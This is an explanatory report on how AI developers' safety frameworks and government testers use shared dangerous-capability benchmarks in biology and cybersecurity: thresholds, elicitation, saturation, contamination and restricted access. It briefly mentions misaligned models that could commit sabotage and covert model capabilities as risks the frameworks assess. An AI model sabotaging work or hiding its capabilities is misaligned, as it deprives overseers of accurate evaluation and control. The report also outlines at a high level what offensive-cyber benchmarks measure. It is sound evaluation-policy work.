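# Shared dangerous-capability benchmarks in AI developers' safety frameworks and government testing

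## Safety frameworks, thresholds and what a shared benchmark is

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes dangerous capabilities that its models might acquire and the safeguards it will add once they do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. By 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most included thresholds of dangerous capability, security for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards against misuse, and conditions for holding back a release.

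A framework of this kind works only if the developer can find out what a model can do. Some of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. When several developers or government institutes run the same benchmark, anyone can cite and compare the scores, which is rarely possible with a company's private tests. But a score measures only performance on those tasks, so someone has to judge what it implies about the real-world dangers the frameworks describe, such as a novice building a biological weapon.

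In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its model Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known software vulnerabilities. The score was relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in its framework. In *Path to Astra* (2026) the company announced that the model had crossed that threshold and that only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

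OpenAI worried that the perfect score might reflect contamination, meaning that the model had seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 V8 vulnerabilities that had been disclosed more recently. V8 is the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and chained them into working attacks.

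### Terms used in testing

A dangerous-capability evaluation is any organised attempt to find out whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Benchmarks are evaluations that are cheap to run and repeat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates "Scalable Evaluations", which are automated tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, from "Deep Dives", which check what the automated tests seem to show. A deep dive might be an attack on the model by human specialists, an outside assessment, or a study in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material.

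The result is evidence of whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Many thresholds are defined in terms of uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a baseline of other resources, such as the internet alone. Without a fixed date for the baseline, each new model could look harmless because it added little to a predecessor that was already dangerous. OpenAI compares the help a novice gets from a model with the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

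Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. Weak elicitation can make a score too low. A model may refuse a question about pathogens that it could have answered, or fail a hacking task because it lacked the right software. OpenAI's policy is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the same model.

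Developers do not always draw out a model's full capabilities when they test it. Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy page its lapses from the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, and best-of-N, in which the tester samples several answers and keeps the best. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. Readers could not have detected the problem from the scores alone.

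Testers often compare a model's score with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. ExploitBench became saturated when Astra scored 100%. If a later model also scores 100%, the benchmark won't show how much stronger that model is.

A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold. If a developer cannot rule a threshold out, it can make a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as past the threshold without evidence that it is. OpenAI largely did this with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, it wrote that early tests and expert assessments had left it unable to rule out the Critical level. It tightened security and paused any internal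 work with the model that did not meet the stricter requirements. More than three weeks later, it stated that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. The difference between a precautionary classification and a finding that a model has crossed a threshold matters to anyone who cites a classification as proof of what a model can do.

Developers publish most of this evidence in a system card, which accompanies a model and reports its test results and the release decision.

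### What "shared" can mean

If a benchmark's builders publish all of its questions, anyone can run the test, check the scoring and dispute a developer's figure. But published questions end up in training data, and a model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. OpenAI ran into this problem with ExploitBench. In biology, a good set of questions and answers about handling pathogens should also be kept from people who might misuse it.

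Some benchmark builders keep their questions private, which makes contamination less likely, and let several developers run them. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety to test practical laboratory troubleshooting. Outsiders can compare scores on such a benchmark but can't inspect the questions. Each developer also chooses its own prompts, tools and number of attempts, so differences between scores may partly reflect how hard each company tried.

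When a single evaluator tests every developer's models under the same conditions, differences in scores more reliably reflect differences between the models. The UK AI Security Institute does this with "The Last Ones" (TLO), a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. But the public must rely on the evaluator's account of what it ran, and the evaluator relies on developers for access to unreleased models.

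The UK institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

### The thresholds as written

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI judged Astra by the wording of version 2 of its framework, from April 2025. That wording may change soon, because OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to fit the abilities of future models. The table gives the third version of Google DeepMind's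 framework, from September 2025.

OpenAI has two levels in each area. At High, a model significantly increases a risk that already exists, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At Critical, the model creates a way to cause severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

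| Area | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | *Known weapons:* the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. *Novel weapons:* the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human help | The model gives actors with low to moderate resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe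 scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | The model gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
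| Automated AI research | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible major cause | The model does as much for OpenAI's researchers as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would have done in 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time for a generation of improvement to a fifth of the 2024 figure for several months | AI use has pushed progress substantially above historical rates, or the model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

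Anthropic and OpenAI set similar thresholds for known biological and chemical weapons. Both consider someone with basic technical training and ask whether the model makes the difference. A benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting gives fairly direct evidence on that question, because practical know-how is one of the things such a person lacks. It gives much less direct evidence on the upper thresholds. Anthropic's describes a team with millions of dollars and people fresh from top doctoral programmes, working towards a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. That work presumably requires skill at rescuing failed experiments, but a high score on troubleshooting is weak evidence of the ability to design a new agent.

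The cyberattack row has a gap because Anthropic's RSP sets no threshold for cyberattack. Two of the RSP's four thresholds cover weapons, and one covers AI research. The fourth covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, meaning AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could commit serious sabotage. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents for its duties under laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risk. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for that law, does cover cyberattack. A score like Astra's on ExploitBench would therefore count towards a named threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not under Anthropic's RSP.

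Anthropic's most precise threshold is for automated research. Its models would meet it if they could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubled, which Anthropic defines as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. For example, if developers ordinarily use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, their effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. Doubling that pace would mean growth by a factor of about 9 × 9 = 81 in a single year. The pace has to be double both what Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. Automation, as opposed to more staff or more chips, also has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the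 increase. Doubling each researcher's output would not be enough, since that might not double the rate of progress.

OpenAI's Critical level for the same area is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. An example would be making the improvement from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. The baselines differ, so the two companies' figures are not exactly comparable. Still, a lab whose rate of progress had doubled could be past Anthropic's threshold and well short of OpenAI's Critical level.

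Neither company's thresholds name a benchmark score that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI comes closer, because each of its automated evaluations has an "indicative threshold", a level of performance set in advance as a sign that a model may have reached the capability in question. But the framework gives no figures for these levels, and reaching one does not settle whether the model has the capability. That finding also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

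If a model stays under OpenAI's indicative levels, the company's reviewers may conclude without a deep dive that it has not crossed the threshold. If it exceeds them, the reviewers can accept that it has crossed the threshold or order a deep dive first. This difference seems reasonable because a model that fails an easier stand-in for a dangerous task, after a serious attempt at elicitation, probably cannot do the task itself, whereas success on the stand-in does not show that it can.

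### Who decides

At OpenAI, staff compile the results of the automated evaluations in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs more study. If the model has crossed one, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report and then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could happen and the evidence that each safeguard works. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

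It is not certain who now prepares the evidence at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company does next. The officer also makes judgement calls on what the policy means. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board, receive the decision afterwards.

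As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose the danger anyway, so its own model adds little.

OpenAI has a provision for the same situation. It may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if it says so publicly, keeps its own protections above the other company's, and finds that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Under both policies, the capabilities of a competitor's model may therefore change what a developer requires of its own model. Scores on a benchmark that both companies run are an obvious source of evidence about those capabilities.

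Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it approves the choice of reviewers. OpenAI brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them and suitable testers are available. Outside reviewers cannot stop a release at either company. The executives who weigh the evidence are also responsible for their company's commercial results. A published score on a shared benchmark is one of the few parts of the evidence that outsiders can check against another source.

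### From planned tests to written arguments

The first RSP was more mechanical. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, it defined levels of capability and matched each to a set of required protections, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the protections were not ready. It also specified evaluations in advance, set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, and aimed for a sixfold buffer, a safety margin meant to ensure that the evaluations gave warning well before further scaling took a model to the next level.

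This worked for about a year. By October 2024, Anthropic had found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named for testing autonomy with ones it thought better, and that its tests in one domain did not establish the sixfold buffer because it had no technique that could predict the buffer with confidence. These lapses are small, but the last two reflect a problem with fixing tests in advance, since a company that does so must either run tests it no longer believes in or depart from its own policy.

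Version 2.0, published that October, therefore dropped the prespecified evaluations. Anthropic would instead make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Version 2.1, published in March 2025, also removed the promise to define the evaluations for the next safety level by the time a model reached the current one. The safety levels and the commitment to pause remained.

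When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

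Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, followed two weeks later. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and open the company's decisions to more scrutiny. The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy is that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. So the company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations on its own. Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company had given up that right.

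Anthropic says it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or on what protections will then be necessary. Instead of setting fixed lists of evaluations and protections, it asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low. It publishes its own arguments every three to six months in Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly released models and some internal ones. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the case on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A list of limitations and Claude's own review of the assessment follow.

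A written argument about risk is more honest than a list of tests that the company would have to replace within a year, but it is harder for an outsider to check. A critic could previously, in principle, ask whether the model had passed a named test, but now has to challenge a long argument, parts of which may be redacted. Anthropic concedes a version of the problem when it writes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. Shared benchmarks have, if anything, become more useful as the frameworks have come to rely on them less, because they give different developers' arguments some common reference points.

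The thresholds have also kept changing. Anthropic reworded the one on AI research in April 2026 and again in July, and the one on novel weapons in May. The July change addressed the case where progress is steady only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. It said the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

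OpenAI has revised its framework less often. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which had played no part in practice, and stopped tracking persuasion. It also split the old model autonomy category, keeping thresholds for self-improvement but moving long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research areas. Nuclear and radiological risks moved to that list too. One of the five conditions for tracking a danger is that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm, so an area without good evaluations can fall outside the thresholds.

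Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated AI research. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for its planned share offering, Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go. Anthropic said it based the determination on its expectations of future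 models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

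## Choosing a benchmark that several developers can use

A score can serve as a common reference point only if its benchmark is worth citing, and developers have many benchmarks to choose from. In cybersecurity alone, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) screened 24 benchmarks for scores that could be used to estimate risk. It followed the selection process in Murray and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which has three criteria. The benchmark must be unsaturated, meaning that the best models still score well below the maximum. The research community must accept it as a meaningful measure. Finally, specialists must independently judge that its tasks match steps in the threat.

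Murray and colleagues wanted to estimate harm from test scores. They considered richer evidence, such as expert attacks on a model and trials that compare people working with and without AI. But such studies are expensive, and each covers only one model, which is soon replaced. A benchmark is cheap enough to run on every model, so developers can also share one.

Two of the criteria, saturation and acceptance, are harder to apply than they seem. A benchmark can saturate because models have become more capable or because they have trained on its questions, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone. Murray and colleagues judge acceptance by citation counts and places on influential leaderboards, which measure popularity as much as quality. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) ask for independent replication instead, but in practice they also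 count a benchmark as validated when more than one developer uses it.

Anterola and colleagues rated the main candidates in July 2026, using some scores that were already out of date. The table keeps their three criteria and adds WMDP, an older test they left out. The newer scores come from SecureBio and from SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The expert scores on WMDP and ProtocolQA come from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025).

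| Benchmark | Human and model scores | Room left at the top | Accepted by others | Bearing on the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Experts 60%; o1 about 87%; Grok 4.6 90.0% on the biology part | Almost none | Yes | Low: textbook knowledge |
| ProtocolQA | Experts 79%; o3 78%. On an open-ended version, Grok 4.5 87.0% and Grok 4.6 79.6% | Little | Yes | Moderate: ordinary laboratory protocols |
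| VCT | Experts 22.1%; o3 43.8% in April 2025; GPT-5.5 52.0% in April 2026; Grok 4.6 67.4% | Some | Yes | Fairly high: practical virology |
| Cybench | Best models about 93%; human solving times show how hard each task is | Almost none | Yes | Moderate: contest puzzles |
| CyberGym | About 20% in the original paper (2025); 78% to 84% for five models in 2026 | Little | Partly: developers use their own set-ups | High: real software flaws |
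| TLO | No complete attack by any model from before 2026; six in ten attempts by July 2026 | Some in July 2026, probably less now | Partly: AISI repeats it, but nobody has replicated it independently | High: a whole attack |

### Two older biology tests

Li and colleagues published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in 2024, with the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio among those involved. It consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon or attack a computer system, including 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

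Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that many of the questions resembled a science quiz. They suggested that this was because the builders mainly wanted to help researchers develop "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model. A test of unlearning has to distinguish a model that knows a subject from one that has lost that knowledge, so the questions don't need to resemble the work of making a weapon.

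ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse. It tests whether models can find errors that its developers added to published laboratory protocols. This is closer to practical work than WMDP, but Ho and Berg doubted that invented errors resemble the ones that happen in laboratories. They also pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. In the original version, the model picks from a list of answers. In an open-ended version, it must name the single most important mistake, which makes guessing much harder.

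Both tests meet the criterion of acceptance. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, lists WMDP and LAB-Bench among the commonly used biology benchmarks. Saturation is the bigger problem. Grok 4.6 scored about seven points lower than Grok 4.5 on open-ended ProtocolQA, although SpaceXAI reported that the newer model had improved on VCT and on other practical questions from LAB-Bench. The two models scored within a point of each other on WMDP's biology questions. When models score this high, a few badly worded questions may be enough to change their ranking.

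A saturated test still has some use for weaker models. As Ho and Berg argue, a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little biological risk. A developer can therefore run WMDP on a small model and compare its score with that of an older model it has already judged safe. The test no longer provides much information about a company's most capable model.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

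SecureBio built VCT to measure knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out. Virologists learn much of their trade from colleagues, such as how to read an ambiguous image of a cell culture or what to change after an experiment fails. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with a photograph or a microscope image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, SecureBio researcher Cai describes the model's task as deciding which factors to change and which are irrelevant.

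SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation wrote the test. SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at an American Society of Virology conference. They had at least a year of graduate-level research and averaged almost six years of experience. Sixty-eight of them contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and writers and reviewers did not know each other's identities. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with web search and dropped any that the non-experts could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only.

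The builders also limited VCT to methods that are useful for both ordinary research and misuse, along with some closely related ones. They left out general molecular biology, which would have made the test less specific, and a small amount of virology that SecureBio considered too hazardous even for a restricted test. VCT therefore does not measure how dangerous a model's answers are. Skill at rescuing a failed experiment helps both a vaccine researcher and someone with a harmful purpose.

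To set the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they considered their strongest, excluding any questions they had helped write or review. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had already beaten the median expert in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

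The scoring rule is much of the reason these numbers are so low. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the format that SecureBio recommends. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Four statements allow 16 possible selections and ten allow 1,024, so a random guess succeeds between about 6% and 0.1% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. The rule also fits the subject, since advice that is mostly right can still ruin an experiment.

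All-or-nothing scoring also lowers scores sharply for small lapses. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%, which is close to the real expert baseline. An expert who scores 22% may therefore still be right about most single statements. Someone who was right about 89% of them would score about 44%, close to o3's result. On these assumptions, the model scores twice as high as the experts because it makes roughly half as many errors on single statements.

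The experts' low average also raises doubts about the answer key. A few virologists agreed on each answer, but SecureBio was surprised by how often another specialist disagreed with it. SecureBio thinks models reproduce the consensus better than one person can because they have learned many experts' views from their training data. It also noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer from the official one, and in some of these the models' answer may be correct. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one mistaken statement in the answer key invalidates a whole question, so even a perfect virologist may score somewhat below 100%.

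Of the three biology tests, only VCT still separates the strongest models. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before its release, and it scored 52.0%, above every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to score above all the experts. Grok 4.6 later reached 67.4% in SpaceXAI's own testing. If scores keep rising at this pace, VCT will soon be saturated.

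SecureBio released a second version, VCT-V2, in July 2026. It has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, and is more than a shortened copy of the first. Reflection AI ran the text-only questions on 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1% on the same questions. Scores on VCT-V2 are not directly comparable with scores on the original test, and text-only scores are not comparable with scores that include the images, so anyone citing a VCT score needs to give the version and say whether the images were included.

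### Three kinds of cybersecurity test

Zhang and colleagues published Cybench in 2024. Its tasks come from capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is easy to check because the model either finds the text or doesn't. Each task also has a "first solve time", the time the fastest competitors in the contest took, which indicates how hard the task is for humans. A developer can therefore report how many tasks a model solves and how hard those tasks are.

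These features made Cybench attractive for estimating risk. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) asked specialists to translate Cybench results into probabilities in a model of cyberattack, and suggested using the same translation for future models. But by July 2026 the best models solved about 93% of the tasks. The next model can hardly score higher, so its score would reveal little about how much more dangerous it is. Anterola and colleagues excluded Cybench for this reason. They also rated it only partially relevant, because a contest puzzle doesn't require a model to carry an attack through several phases.

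CyberGym, published by Wang, Shi and colleagues in 2025, uses flaws from real software and has 1,507 tasks in its full set. The model receives a known vulnerability and has to reproduce the crash it causes. The score is the share of vulnerabilities it reproduces. This is closer to an attacker's work than solving a puzzle is, although finding an unreported flaw is harder than exploiting a known one.

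The benchmark became saturated within about a year. Anterola and colleagues still listed it as unsaturated because the original paper reported a score of roughly 20%. They set aside the 81.8% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI had used a subset of the tasks and its own test software. Other developers have since published similar figures. SpaceXAI lists five models between 78.1% and 83.6%, with its own Grok 4.6 at 79.7%. It took its rivals' scores from their system cards, so differences in how each company ran the test complicate the comparison. Even if the set-ups were identical, a range of less than six points would do little to distinguish the five models.

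TLO tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The model starts with a foothold in a simulated corporate network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must explore the network, steal passwords or other credentials, move between machines and figure out how unfamiliar software works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how Folkerts and colleagues grouped the attack's 32 steps into nine milestones and gave each model five separate attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Testing one model can therefore take up to half a billion tokens, far more than a set of written questions would take.

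A multi-step test such as TLO lets the evaluator see how far a model gets. A model that completes half the steps has clearly done better than one that stops at the second, whereas the evaluator can't tell how close a model came to solving a puzzle it failed. The test also has a natural maximum, the complete attack, which is easier to explain to a non-specialist than a percentage on a list of questions.

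Anterola and colleagues chose TLO as their main indicator for cyberattack. They called it unsaturated because the best models averaged 22 of the 32 steps. But they also recorded one model finishing the entire attack in six attempts out of ten, so TLO is closer to saturation than it looks from the average. Much of it would probably be easy for OpenAI's Astra, which has produced working attacks on hardened systems. A more basic limit is that every model starts from the same foothold, so TLO doesn't test whether a model can get in, as a real attacker must.

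Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent in biology to TLO in cybersecurity. They divide a biological attack into six stages and place VCT at one of them. The closest thing to a test of the whole sequence is a trial in which people plan or carry out the work with a model's help, but developers have no common design for these trials. This difference is understandable, because a computer can simulate a corporate network fairly closely, while much biological work happens at a laboratory bench.

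### Open, restricted and private questions

Whoever builds a benchmark must also decide who may see the questions. Publishing them lets outsiders find faults. Critics could challenge the invented errors in ProtocolQA, for example, because FutureHouse had explained how it made them. Outside checks matter because a company has some incentive to test for dangerous abilities less thoroughly than it could. Ho and Berg note that a worrying result brings delays and extra safeguards, which creates this incentive.

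But published questions can leak into training data, as OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench, and in biology they can also help an attacker. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biological safety tests into three groups: what developers can tell the public, what they should tell only trusted experts, and what they should keep to themselves. The paper covers attention hazards as well as information hazards, since even a report without dangerous instructions could draw a malicious person's attention to a promising idea.

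WMDP combines two of these levels. Its questions are public, but the collection of biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning is not. Researchers request the collection through CAIS and SecureBio's form, *Access to CAIS & SecureBio WMDP-Bio Unlearning Forget Corpora*, where they give their affiliations, name their collaborators and promise not to pass the papers on.

All of VCT is restricted, and the Frontier Model Forum did much to bring that about. According to its *Latest from the FMF*, it supported the test's development through the AI Safety Fund, which makes grants for safety research. The questions are available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on the biological risks of AI. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 described VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". The tracking website TakeoverBench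 quotes that phrase in *Biological weapons development* as its reason for choosing VCT over other biology tests.

SecureBio also licenses its tests to several leading developers. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its evaluations in their model cards or risk frameworks. Access extends beyond the largest companies. Reflection AI, a newer company, used several of the evaluations to test its first open-weight model in November 2026.

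The arrangement has its own weaknesses. Critics without access can't examine the disputed answers in VCT and have to argue from a few sample questions. Every developer that holds the test must also avoid training on it, even by accident, and outsiders can't easily confirm that it has done so. SecureBio has a potential conflict of interest, because it receives grants from an industry body and licenses its tests to companies whose models it grades. These are good reasons for regulators and academics to use the access they have, but they are not evidence that any score is wrong.

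A benchmark's builder can make restricted scores more trustworthy by running the test itself. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results for models from nine companies over more than three years, all tested with the same settings.

Restricting a benchmark also lets its builder test more sensitive subjects. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has 100 questions about laboratory work with the viruses that worry biosecurity experts most. That makes it more relevant to weapons than VCT and riskier to publish. It only partly avoids saturation, though. SecureBio puts the median expert's score below 31%, while the 13 open-weight models that Reflection AI tested scored between 48% and 61%.

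Another of its tests, World-Class Biology, requires knowledge that only a few leading specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in SecureBio's testing, while the average biologist with a doctorate scores below 14%. Models write free-form answers to its 96 questions, and Reflection AI used a jury of three other models to grade them. Murray and colleagues avoid benchmarks of this kind because changing the AI grader makes old and new scores hard to compare. A benchmark builder may have to accept that drawback, since questions with fixed answers have tended to saturate quickly.

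Tests that a developer keeps entirely to itself can be very good. Anterola and colleagues rated Anthropic's trials with experts as the most relevant to real risk among the biology evidence they considered. A developer can also repeat a private test on each of its models to track their progress, with little danger that the answers have leaked.

But the result measures only one company's models. Ho and Berg give the example of o4-mini, which OpenAI released in 2025 and which was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had run a trial of how much Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. The trial didn't include o4-mini, so outsiders couldn't tell how it would have done. A reader might guess from the two models' scores on VCT, but that comparison would depend on the shared test, not the trial.

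Outsiders may struggle to interpret a private result even for the model it covers. In the same trial, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk, and people with only the internet scored 25%. Ho and Berg observed that five times 25% is 125%. That would make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but the system card did not give the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Similar names can also cause confusion. SpaceXAI has an internal test called "Biosecurity VCT", on which Grok 4.6 scored 47.8%, almost 20 points below its score on VCT itself.

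A developer could try to compare its model with a rival's by running its private test on the rival's released model. Outsiders rarely get a helpful-only version, so the developer would usually have to test with the rival's safeguards on, and a low score might mean only that the model refused to answer. This is a problem for a company that wants to relax its own safeguards because a competitor has released an equally dangerous model, as OpenAI's framework permits. With a shared benchmark, each developer can test its own model without refusals and publish a score that the other can use.

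## Running and reporting the test so that scores can be compared

How a developer runs a shared benchmark can change the score considerably. In spring 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 and o1 models both scored 59% on VCT. SecureBio later tested the same models and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, point to the answer format. OpenAI asked the models to pick the one correct option, while SecureBio used its all-or-nothing format. The easier format may have been close to saturation, which would explain why o3 scored no higher than o1 on it. OpenAI also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

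Testers must also decide, among other things, which version of the model to test, how to count refusals, what tools and computing power to supply, and how many attempts to allow.

### The version of the model

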